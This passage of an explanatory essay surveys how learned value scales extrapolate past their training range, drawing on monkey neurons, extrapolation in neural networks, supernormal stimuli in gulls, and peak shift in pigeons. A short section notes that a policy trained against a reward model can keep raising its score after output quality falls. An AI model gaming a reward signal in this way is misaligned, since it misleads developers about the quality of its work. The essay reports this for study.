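# How Learned Representations of Value Behave Beyond the Range Seen in Training

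## What a learned scale of value is, and why training does not fix what lies beyond it

A value representation is a quantity inside an animal or an artificial system that rises with how good, rewarding or preferred something is to that system, and that influences its choices. For example, some cells in a monkey's brain fire faster when an experimenter offers more juice. Some artificial neural networks compute a score for each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. A value representation is shaped by a limited set of cases, either during the system's own learning or, for inherited responses, during evolution. Its training range is the set of inputs and internal states that occurred in that period. Extrapolation is whatever the representation outputs outside that range.

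Outside the training range, an open-ended response keeps rising, a saturating response levels off, and a peaked response reaches a maximum and then falls. The difference matters because a system tends to choose options it values highly. Given enough freedom, a system with an open-ended scale may choose an option or reach a state unlike anything that shaped the scale, while one with a peaked scale may stay close to what it saw in training.

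Biology has well-known examples. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* gives the human example of a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the environment where human taste evolved. Peak shift is a related effect of learning. After an animal learns to respond to a rewarded stimulus and not to a similar, unrewarded one, it responds most strongly to a stimulus that lies past the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

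### Value scales in brains and in networks

Neuroscientists who study choice treat value as a single measure that combines everything that makes a reward more or less desirable. *Representations of Value in the Brain* lists the reward's size and probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort needed to get it. If animals compare unlike goods on one scale, some part of the nervous system should represent that scale.

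In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) studied a good candidate for a learned scale of value in monkeys. The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts while the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The researchers used the choices to calculate an exchange rate between the juices. In one session, a drop of the preferred juice was worth about four drops of the other. "Offer value" cells responded to the value of one of the juices, and on average their firing rate varied almost linearly with that value.

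The slope of the line depends on the range of values on offer. When the largest offer doubles, the slope falls by about half, so the cell's full range of firing rates covers the new range of values. Across 220 sessions in which the researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through, the monkeys' exchange rate between the juices stayed the same on average. The same firing rate can therefore stand for two drops of juice at one time and four drops an hour later. A straight line within one session is weak evidence of how a neuron would respond to an offer ten times larger, because the neuron has a maximum firing rate and its slope adjusts with experience.

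Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found graded responses in another brain region, the amygdala, that matched each monkey's trade-off between reward size and probability. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) cites experiments in which electrical stimulation causally linked orbitofrontal activity to monkeys' choices. It is less certain whether these cells carry one combined scale. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that orbitofrontal neurons encoded the value of whichever attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes.

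An artificial neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A unit is one entry in the list. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A feature is a unit or direction that responds to a recognizable property of the input. If that property is how good something is, the feature can serve as a value scale. The weighted sum for a direction has no built-in maximum, since multiplying every entry in the activation by ten also multiplies the sum by ten.

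Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a scale of this kind in language models. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of the units as with all of them. They then set the most important 1% of units in one early layer to zero. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random units left it at 77.0%. Accuracy on one test of factual recall rose slightly, from 42.6% to 46.2%.

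The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the units they picked may overlap with units that have large activations for other reasons. The experiment also does not show whether the model uses its estimate of success to choose between courses of action, since damage to many kinds of unit could impair its reasoning. On present evidence, the monkey cells fit the definition of a value representation better than the model's units do.

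Many features track how much of something is present without representing its value. A unit in an image classifier may respond more strongly the more an image looks like a goldfish, but it represents only a concept. The classifier does not prefer goldfish, and nothing it does brings about more of them. Of the nine cases that follow, those on image classifiers, on neurons in monkey visual cortex and on concept steering in language models concern only concepts, so they are evidence about value by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for the shape of a response, since similar learning produces both kinds of feature and an experimenter can maximize either. It is much weaker for whether a system would seek out the extreme by itself, because representing a concept does not give a system a reason to seek more of it. The dimension from bad to good, or from unpleasant to pleasant, is usually called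 valence. Here the term refers to a functional role and does not imply conscious experience.

### Three functions that fit the same data

Suppose that x measures some property of an option, that every training example has x between 0 and 1, and that the correct value v in each example equals x. All three functions in the table fit these examples perfectly.

| Function | Type of response | Value at x = 10 | Best option for an optimizer that can reach x = 10 |
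|---|---|---|---|
| v = x | open-ended | 10 | x = 10 |
| v = min(x, 1) | saturating | 1 | any x from 1 to 10 |
| v = x up to 1, then 2 − x | peaked | −8 | x = 1 |

More data between 0 and 1 would not distinguish these functions. Each has zero error on every example, so they score equally on any measure of training performance.

A very small network can represent all three. A ReLU unit outputs the positive part of its input: r(z) equals z when z is positive, and 0 otherwise. Take one unit that receives x and another that receives x − 1, and add their outputs with a weight w on the latter:

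v = r(x) + w · r(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, the unit that receives x − 1 outputs 0, so v = x for any w. Above 1, v = x + w(x − 1), a straight line with slope 1 + w. In that range, v equals x if w is 0, 1 if w is −1, and 2 − x if w is −2.

The formula also shows why gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change w. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the error. On these examples w has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random starting value. Many training procedures also shrink all weights a little at every step, which would pull w toward 0 and the function toward v = x, even though the examples fit any value of w equally well.

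The option the optimizer chooses depends on the sign of the slope beyond 1, however small the slope is. With w = −0.99, the slope is 0.01 and v is only 1.09 at x = 10, but the optimizer still chooses x = 10, the largest possible value. With w = −1.01, the slope is −0.01 and the optimizer chooses x = 1, the edge of the training range. The two scales differ too little to matter for most purposes.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree within any fixed tolerance inside the window and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Its example compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it. The ninth-degree version stays within 0.01 of the sine between −π and π, but at x = 10 the sine is about −0.54 and the polynomial is about 1,448. Only an assumption from outside the data, such as that the process repeats,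 can settle which continuation is right.

### How trained networks continue beyond their data

The training data do not determine how a learned function continues outside their range, but the architecture and training method usually favor one continuation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied plain feedforward ReLU networks. It proved that the output of very wide two-layer networks, under idealized training, approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. In experiments with networks of different depths and widths, the output became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, with a straight line accounting for more than 99% of its variation. As a result, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued a linear function correctly when the training examples covered all directions, but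 errors were much larger when the researchers held one input dimension constant or restricted some dimensions to a single sign. In a network of this type, a value scale that is still rising at the edge of its training range will therefore tend to keep rising.

Other kinds of unit behave differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3, where its highest value is 9. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have a floor and a ceiling, leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so a saturating response can rise well above every value in training before it flattens. The third network used GELU units, smooth relatives of ReLU that are standard in language models. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but 14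 of the 15 GELU networks that the researchers tested grew without limit on both sides, because each contained units that grew in each direction.

Most current language models also contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the activation at a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the data. They also trained networks of ordinary size to fit a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon leveled off. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds as well as on the architecture. The researchers proved that low training error alone does not ensure a bound, because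 a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the data perfectly and still let its output grow without limit.

Classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities, and the highest probability serves as the network's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. For random noise images, the median multiplier that produced 99.9% confidence was only 1.5 to 28, depending on the dataset. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. When the researchers forced the enlarged images back into the valid pixel range, the classifiers' confidence was still above 95% for more than 98% of them.

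Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite. They tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar images and texts, such as blurred photographs, sketches of objects and reviews by new customers. Across eight datasets, the outputs drifted toward a constant, roughly the best single answer to give regardless of the input.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for labeling an image correctly, −4 for labeling it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. With ten possible labels, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images grew noisier and less familiar, the network's predictions moved toward these values, so the predicted reward for the correct label fell. A policy that chose the action with the highest predicted reward therefore abstained more often.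 They attribute the drift to the weights, which pass on the activation patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce different patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's constant terms determine most of the output.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile these findings by pointing to bounded outputs, normalization and high-dimensional inputs, all of which favor a constant output. The first two cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the drift in networks with a squared-error loss, whose outputs are unbounded, and saw the shrinking signal in networks without normalization. How the input departs from the training data probably matters more. Moving along a ray makes an input larger but keeps its pattern, so the signal grows. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch changes the pattern but keeps the input roughly the same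 size, so the signal weakens. Ziomek and colleagues offer a related theoretical reason, which is that in very high dimensions, the quantity that governs how a wide ReLU network extrapolates is nearly constant for inputs of modest size.

The exceptions to the drift matter most for optimization. When Kang and colleagues used an algorithm to alter images of digits to mislead a classifier, the classifier's outputs moved away from the constant and its activations grew. An age predictor also broke the pattern by giving higher ages for faces with speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Hein and colleagues found that their digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 46%. After an algorithm adjusted the noise to raise confidence, the average was 100%, though the images still looked nothing like digits. A drift toward a constant therefore protects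 against unfamiliar inputs that turn up by chance, but does little against a search for high scores.

A bounded scale does not solve the problem either. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined value functions that a network had learned from fixed records of past behavior. In four such records, the average action size was between 62% and 84% of the maximum possible. A policy trained to maximize the learned value chose actions at 95% to 99% of the maximum, or 94% to 99% with layer normalization. Layer normalization limits how high the learned value can go, but the highest point can still lie outside the data. The proposed remedy includes a penalty on actions far beyond anything the agent could perform, which is meant to bend the function downward past the edge of the data so that it peaks instead of continuing to rise.

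Networks can sometimes extrapolate well. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites work in scientific computing where trained networks stayed accurate much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Rocha and colleagues give a simple example in which a ReLU network extends the function |x| far beyond its data almost without error. The function consists of straight pieces, which such a network can represent exactly, and the training data include its only corner. For human or animal preferences, we have no similar assurance that the network can represent their true shape or that the examples include every point where that shape changes direction.

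### Four ways to optimize a scale

The simplest way to optimize a scale is to choose among the available inputs, as a monkey does with juice. The outcome can then be extreme only if an extreme input is already available. If every available input has x between 0 and 1, all three functions in the table lead to the same choice.

Searching for new inputs removes that limit. Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, searches for the input that makes a chosen unit or feature respond most strongly. The algorithm typically starts from noise and changes the input step by step to raise the response. It can build an input that no camera or author would produce.

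Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, without going through the input. Activation steering does this by adding a vector in a chosen direction while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept. The steering strength is the size of that vector, usually expressed as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer. The resulting activations may be off-manifold, which means far from the region of activation or input space that ordinary data occupy, and there may be no input that would produce them. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex is a rough biological counterpart.

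Finally, a developer can train a policy, a system that produces actions or text, to increase the score. This is how developers use a reward model, a network that learns from human or machine preferences how to score outputs. Training the policy makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including any that score well for reasons the reward model's training examples never covered, so the score can keep rising after the quality of the outputs has begun to fall.

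The same three questions apply to each of the nine cases:

1. Does the response keep rising outside the training range?
2. Does the extreme still contain the thing that the system valued or, for a concept, the thing that the feature detected? The noise images that drew full confidence from a digit classifier contained no digit.
3. Who or what does the optimizing? An extreme that appears only when an experimenter searches for it is weak evidence that the system would go there by itself.

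## Gull chicks and gull eggs: responses stronger than nature ever called for

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. Incubator-hatched chicks that have never seen a parent peck in the same way, so the response is largely inherited. The response's training range is the set of bills and other objects that gull chicks encountered while it evolved. Biologists have tested chicks with artificial bills outside that range, and adult gulls with artificial eggs.

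The researchers counted pecks or recorded which of two eggs a gull took, and inferred an internal scale from this behavior. The egg tests are better evidence about value because they involved a choice. If a chick sees two models separately and pecks faster at one, that shows only that the model draws a stronger response.

### The red spot and a corrected experiment

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the gull chick a standard example of instinct. His 1948 paper, *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described an earlier test in which the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads. Goethe had left one bill natural and painted the red spot on the other yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural bill and 26 times at the painted one. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

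Tinbergen then tried cardboard heads with spots of several colors. In his 1948 results, the chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He blamed his method, because he had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others and thought the chicks had become used to it. According to Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he never fully tested this idea. He ran a new experiment with only red and black, presented equally often, and the chicks preferred red. He used that result to calculate a correction factor, which he applied to the original data. He was open about the correction at first, but he left it out of his 1951 and 1953 books.

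Some sixty years later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the original experiment with replicas of the models. They also ran a version that Tinbergen had described but never carried out, in which all the models appeared equally often. When the red-spotted model appeared more often than the others, it was again not the favorite. With equal presentations, it was the favorite, and the other models kept their ranking. The preference for red is real, and Tinbergen was right about the cause of his odd result, although some of his best-known numbers came from a calculation.

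The replication also confirmed that chicks lose interest in a model they see too often. The number of pecks therefore depends on the chick's recent experience as well as on the model, which makes it harder to derive a fixed scale from peck counts.

### A red rod that outdoes a parent's head

In a larger study published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified. The chicks pecked more at some models, such as those with a long, narrow bill, than at a normal head. They responded most strongly to an object with no head, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

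Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it in the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the herring gull that also has a red spot on its bill. Ross-Smith hatched chicks in an incubator and counted their pecks at each model over 30 seconds. The lifelike model was a flat card shaped like a gull's head in profile. In an earlier test, chicks had pecked at a flat card head about as often as at a real one. Ross-Smith compared the rod with the card head in three experiments, which differed in the other models the chicks saw.

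| Other models in the experiment | Chicks | Pecks at the card head | Pecks at the rod | Rod as a share of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The underside of a gull's head | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 127% |
| Heads with one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 201% |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 109% |

The rod drew 21 or 22 pecks on average every time, while the average for the same card head ranged from 10 to 20. In the third experiment, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the other models in that experiment were so attractive that they made the chicks peck more overall. The size of the rod's advantage therefore depends heavily on context. The response also seems to have a ceiling, which may be set as much by how fast a day-old chick can peck as by how attractive it finds the rod.

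The second experiment suggests how the rod gets its effect. The rod is longer and thinner than a bill, red all over, and striped. White stripes alone raised the count for the card head by 6.7 pecks. An all-red bill with a yellow spot added 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. These increases total 10.9, close to the 10.5 extra pecks that the rod itself drew compared with the plain head. Tinbergen had described this pattern in other animals as heterogeneous summation, in which different stimuli contribute to one total and only that total determines the strength of the response. Under such a rule, an object can draw a stronger response than the natural one without resembling it, because a large increase in a few components can make up for the loss of all the rest, including the head.

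In the third experiment, however, a head with a long, thin, red bill but no stripes drew 14 pecks, six fewer than the plain head. None of those features had lowered the count when Ross-Smith added it alone, so simple addition does not explain the result.

Ross-Smith also varied some features by degree, which better shows the shape of the response. The bill of the card head was 16.5 mm deep, and the rods were between 1 and 12 mm wide. Chicks pecked 13.3 times at the 1 mm rod, 18.6 times at the 3 and 4.5 mm rods, and 15.7 times at the 12 mm rod. The response therefore peaked at a width well below the depth of the natural bill, although the stripes grew along with the rod and may account for part of the effect. In other tests, the chicks preferred stripes 2 to 3 mm wide, but they showed no consistent preference between a strip of card with three stripes and one striped along its whole length.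 The response thus seems to saturate as stripes are added.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because it resembled the parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. In Ross-Smith's first experiment, chicks pecked at a model of that view no more than at the head in profile. Ross-Smith found more support for a link with food. Parents feed young chicks soft prey, including reddish, segmented worms, and in feeding tests the chicks chose items that shared the rod's stripes, color or thinness. Conover and Miller had earlier found that chicks called to lifelike heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accidental byproduct of how the chick's nervous system works.

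If the food explanation is right, the rod is a weaker example of extrapolation than it first appears. It is far outside the range of parents' bills but fairly similar to the worms that chicks have eaten for many generations. Under either explanation, the chick is responding to something that is neither a parent nor food.

### Eggs that gulls prefer to their own

When an egg lies just outside the nest, a gull rolls it back in with its bill. Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen, used this habit to study what gulls look for in an egg. He painted dummy eggs with different patterns (the University of Groningen has about 200 of them) and also made glass, square and giant eggs. He and his students took these eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, counts twelve breeding seasons of this work between 1951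 and 1974.

In the basic test, the researchers placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. They used size as a common measure for comparing other features. If a gull preferred a green egg to a brown one of the same size, they could offer larger brown eggs until the preference reversed. The difference in size then measured how much the color was worth to the gull. The monkey experiments used the same logic to find the exchange rate between juices.

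Baerends and Rudolf Drent edited a book on the results, *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, in 1982. Delius (1984) reviewed it and was convinced by their case for choosing each test in light of the previous one. But he thought many of their choices looked arbitrary, and that they had not explained the procedure well enough for others to repeat it easily.

The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, so the largest had eight times the normal volume. Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies. They also showed a second, weaker tendency to prefer eggs of normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest dummies. On this interpretation, the attraction was still growing at twice the normal length, the largest size tested, but fear made the birds less likely to retrieve the dummies. Retrieval can then peak at some size even if the attraction keeps increasing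 with size.

Tinbergen had seen a similar conflict over color. Herring gulls throw red objects out of the nest, though he could not explain why. When he gave a gull a bright red egg of normal size and shape, it repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped and pecked at the egg. He concluded that the egg's shape prompted the gull to sit and its color prompted the pecking. If the gull managed to sit, it settled, since it could feel the egg but no longer see it.

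In the Groningen tests, gulls preferred green dummy eggs, followed by brown (the closest to the usual color of their own eggs), yellow, blue and red. They also preferred more numerous, smaller and darker speckles. According to the university's account, shape and size matter to the birds, while color and spots matter little. This is compatible with Delius's summary if color and speckling had real but smaller effects. Even shape was not decisive, because gulls still retrieved and incubated cylinders and prisms.

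As with the chicks' rod, each feature seemed to add to the total response. The researchers combined the best of them in a green dummy that was 50% larger than a normal egg, with dense, dark speckles, and gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs. It is still unclear why dummies that imitated natural eggs were less effective than real ones, and Delius thought that the book did not adequately explain this. The imitations evidently lacked something that gulls respond to, yet the green dummy outdid real eggs.

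### Why evolution may leave one side of a scale open

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, offered a general explanation based on uneven selection. A gull that incubates a pebble or an undersized egg wastes its effort, so evolution favors gulls that respond weakly to small objects. Eggs twice the normal length do not occur in nests, so a preference for them does no harm and selection does not remove it. Training did not correct the weight w in the previous section's small network for the same reason.

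The absence of a penalty explains how a preference for giant eggs can persist. To explain why the preference appears, we also need the fact that animals respond in similar ways to similar stimuli. If a gull's response rises steeply between eggs that are too small and eggs of normal size, it is probably still rising at the normal size, and selection has never reduced it beyond that point. Peak shift in trained animals has the same structure, with rewards in place of selection. Ross-Smith cites simple neural network models by Arak and Enquist in which such preferences also arise as a byproduct, with no benefit to the animal.

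According to Staddon, a response should fall on the side of the range where harmful stimuli existed and keep rising on the other. Responses to egg size fit this account well. Fear of very large eggs also fits if large, unfamiliar objects near a nest have often been dangerous, because selection would then have acted on that side through a different response. This is a plausible guess that the egg experiments did not test.

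Male silver-washed fritillaries, a species of orange butterfly, are limited in a different way, by what their eyes can detect. They recognize females partly by the flashing of their wings. In experiments that Magnus published in 1958, males responded more strongly to flicker faster than any female's wingbeat, up to the rate at which the eye can no longer separate one flash from the next. Above that rate, a flickering pattern looks the same as a steady one. The preference itself may have no upper limit, but males cannot act on differences they cannot see. This fits Staddon's account, since females cannot beat their wings that fast and preferring faster flicker therefore never put males at a disadvantage.

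Other peaks are harder to explain. Chicks pecked less at a 1 mm rod than at a 3 mm one, although they have never been misled by a bill as thin as either. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks may have trouble seeing or hitting such a narrow target, which would be another limit outside the scale. If chicks take the rod for food, the peak may match the width of a suitable worm.

The preference for green eggs over brown ones is harder to explain, because it is not clear what harmful brown object could have pushed the preference toward green. Delius also found it surprising that herring gulls' rather arbitrary preferences were so definite, since the birds face little pressure to recognize their own eggs precisely. If selection did not act on color, one might expect preferences to be weak or to vary from bird to bird.

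Arctic tern chicks also prefer a beak unlike the ones they normally see. Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak that adults have in the breeding season. A contrasting spot on the beak also increased pecking. A preference for contrast would explain these results and the strong effect of the white stripes on the rod. It may come from how eyes and brains detect edges, and such a bias can arise without a history of harmful stimuli.

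Staddon's account is therefore better at explaining why evolution leaves an extreme preference uncorrected than at predicting which extreme an animal will prefer. Uneven selection can set the direction, as with egg size, but so can how the senses work or a response that evolved for another purpose, such as feeding. Ross-Smith describes supernormal preferences as directional but not necessarily open-ended, and the gull experiments support this.

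### What experience changes

Inherited responses start to change soon after hatching. In the 1960s, Jack Hailman studied the chicks of laughing gulls, an American species whose red bill has no spot. Newly hatched chicks often missed when they pecked, but their aim improved over the first days. At first they also pecked about as readily at a model of a herring gull's head as at a model of a laughing gull's. After about a week in the nest, they clearly preferred the model that looked like their parents.

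Ross-Smith saw a similar shift in chicks that had spent some time with their parents. The lightest, and so probably the youngest, were strongly attracted to flat card heads. Heavier chicks pecked less at the cards and more at solid models and real heads. Adult gulls also learn about eggs. After the Groningen researchers made gulls incubate unusual dummy eggs, the birds preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference.

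This kind of learning gives an animal direct evidence only about what it has experienced. A week of meals teaches a chick a great deal about its parents' bills but nothing directly about red rods. Tinbergen and Perdeck still saw the strong response to the rod in older chicks. Among Ross-Smith's incubator chicks, all less than two days old, pecking at the rod increased with age faster than pecking at the head. Those chicks had no parents to learn from, so the increase probably came from hunger and better coordination.

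Contact with the artificial object has a more direct effect. Tinbergen and Perdeck noticed that chicks pecked less after repeated exposure to the models, which never gave them food. They called this negative conditioning, and ten Cate and colleagues measured a similar decline for the red-spotted head. A chick free to keep returning to the rod might therefore lose interest in it, although these experiments were too short to show how far the decline would go.

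### Who does the searching

The researchers found the extreme stimuli by varying the models, keeping the features that worked and combining them. The gulls only responded to what they were given. The chicks pecked at what an experimenter held in front of them, and the adults chose between eggs that someone had placed beside the nest. A gull cannot make a striped rod or a giant green egg on its own, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would try. The results show what gulls prefer when an extreme is available, but some arguments about AI that cite supernormal stimuli require a stronger premise.

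In nature, the closest thing to a search is the evolution of the animals that send signals. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chicks have large, colorful mouths and intense begging calls. Ross-Smith cites evidence that these stimulate the foster parents more than the mouths and calls of their own young do, though another study disputes this. Cuckoo chicks that drew more food were more likely to survive, so over many generations selection could push their signals toward whatever hosts responded to most strongly, without any cuckoo or host seeking the extreme.

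A signal's drawbacks can stop this process early. Female widowbirds prefer males whose tails a researcher has lengthened, but a male has to grow and carry his own tail. Gulls have not evolved white stripes on their bills, even though adding stripes to a model increased pecking more than any other single change. Ross-Smith suggests that such a bill would make chicks waste energy on pecking and distract them from the food. Stripes might also be a poor signal to mates, because the red spot's color depends on an adult's diet and health, and white stripes might not reflect either.

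## Pigeons, finches and small networks: learned preferences that peak past the trained example

When an animal learns a response in a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the training examples and so knows exactly where the training range ends, whereas nobody can list every bill and egg that shaped a gull's responses. The classic experiments used pigeons, which have good color vision and will peck at a lit disk, called a key, to earn grain.

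### Hanson's pigeons

In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometers (nm). Four groups also saw the key lit at a longer wavelength (555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group), where pecking earned nothing. A control group trained only with 550 nm. Hanson then counted every bird's pecks at a range of wavelengths, without giving any food.

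The control pigeons pecked most at 550 nm. Pigeons that had learned to ignore 555 or 560 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, a wavelength they had never been rewarded for pecking. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the shift was larger when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to 550 nm.

The shifted peaks were also higher than the control group's peak. This resembles behavioral contrast, in which a pigeon pecks more at one color when pecking another color starts to bring less food. But Hanson measured how fast the birds pecked and did not offer them a choice between two lit keys, so the stronger response, as with the gull chicks, is only indirect evidence of a higher value.

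Peak shift depends on having an unrewarded stimulus near the rewarded one, on one side of it. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000 Hz tone but not for responding to silence. The birds responded most to 1,000 Hz, and no more to tones far from it than to silence. *When time matters* (2026) explains that two unrewarded stimuli, one on each side of the rewarded one, should produce no shift because their effects push in opposite directions. It cites an experiment with people that found no shift.

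The effect can also be small. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) tested bumblebees with a graded series of six stimuli. The bees visited the stimulus just past the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one, a pattern closer to a plateau than a new peak.

### Spence's two curves

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, 22 years before Hanson's experiment. He suggested that training leaves an animal with a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and a tendency to hold back, strongest at the unrewarded one. Both tendencies weaken as stimuli differ more from these. In his account, the strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

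Suppose that reward leaves a bell curve of height 1 centered on 550 nm, and non-reward leaves one of height 0.6 centered on 560 nm. Let both have a standard deviation of 15 nm. The net response R to a wavelength λ is then

R(λ) = exp(−(λ − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 · exp(−(λ − 560)² / 450)

where 450 is twice the square of 15.

| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
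|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 544 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 577 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The net response peaks near 544 nm. At 550 nm the reward curve is nearly flat at its peak, while the non-reward curve is steep. Moving from 550 to 544 nm therefore lowers the tendency to respond by only 0.08 but lowers the tendency to hold back by 0.14. Both curves fall toward zero at shorter wavelengths and are almost zero at 500 nm. An animal with these preferences that could choose any wavelength would choose one outside the trained pair, but only about 6 nm from the rewarded one.

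By the same arithmetic, the animal should respond least at 577 nm, which is past the unrewarded light and is also a wavelength it has never seen. This is hard to observe when pigeons already peck very little at the unrewarded light. Guttman (1965) therefore first rewarded pecks at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, which raised pecking across that range. He then rewarded only one of two neighboring wavelengths, 550 and 560 nm. After this, the birds pecked least at a wavelength past the unrewarded one, on the side away from the rewarded one.

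The size of the shift depends on the strength of the tendency to hold back. The next table gives the model's predicted peak for each of Hanson's groups, first with a non-reward curve of height 0.6 and then with one as high as the reward curve.

| Unrewarded wavelength (nm) | Peak if the height is 0.6 (nm) | Peak if the height is 1 (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | 545 | 537 |
| 560 | 544 | 540 |
| 570 | 546 | 544 |
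| 590 | 549 | 549 |

With a height of 0.6, the shift is about the same for the three nearest unrewarded wavelengths. With equal heights, the shift grows steadily as the unrewarded wavelength gets closer, as in Hanson's data. The close match at 560 nm is partly luck, because the width of 15 nm is arbitrary.

The model predicts the height of the peak less well. Subtraction can only lower a curve, so a pigeon that learned about an unrewarded light should peck less at every wavelength than a control pigeon. But Hanson's birds pecked more at their favorite wavelength than the controls did at theirs. The model also overestimates the response when two wavelengths are rewarded. If they are 10 nm apart, two curves of height 1 add up to 1.89 at the midpoint, nearly double the response to a single rewarded light. Kalish and Guttman ran this test in 1957 and found only a slight increase.

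People do not always show a peak. Someone who sees a rewarded green and an unrewarded yellowish green may conclude that greener is better, and will then respond most to the greenest light available. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018) notes that peak shift appears when something hinders people from using such rules, and that researchers still disagree about whether other animals can learn them. *When time matters* cites work by Lee and colleagues, who attribute the peak in human data to combining people who follow such a rule with people who judge by similarity to the rewarded stimulus. An average curve with a peak can therefore include individuals whose response keeps rising, because people make different assumptions about the same training examples.

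### Why loudness behaves differently from color

Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) trained rats with noise at two levels, 78 and 87 decibels. One group earned rewards for responding to the louder noise, and the other for responding to the quieter one. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising past it. Rats rewarded for the quieter noise responded more as it became quieter still, so the effect was not simply a preference for loud noise.

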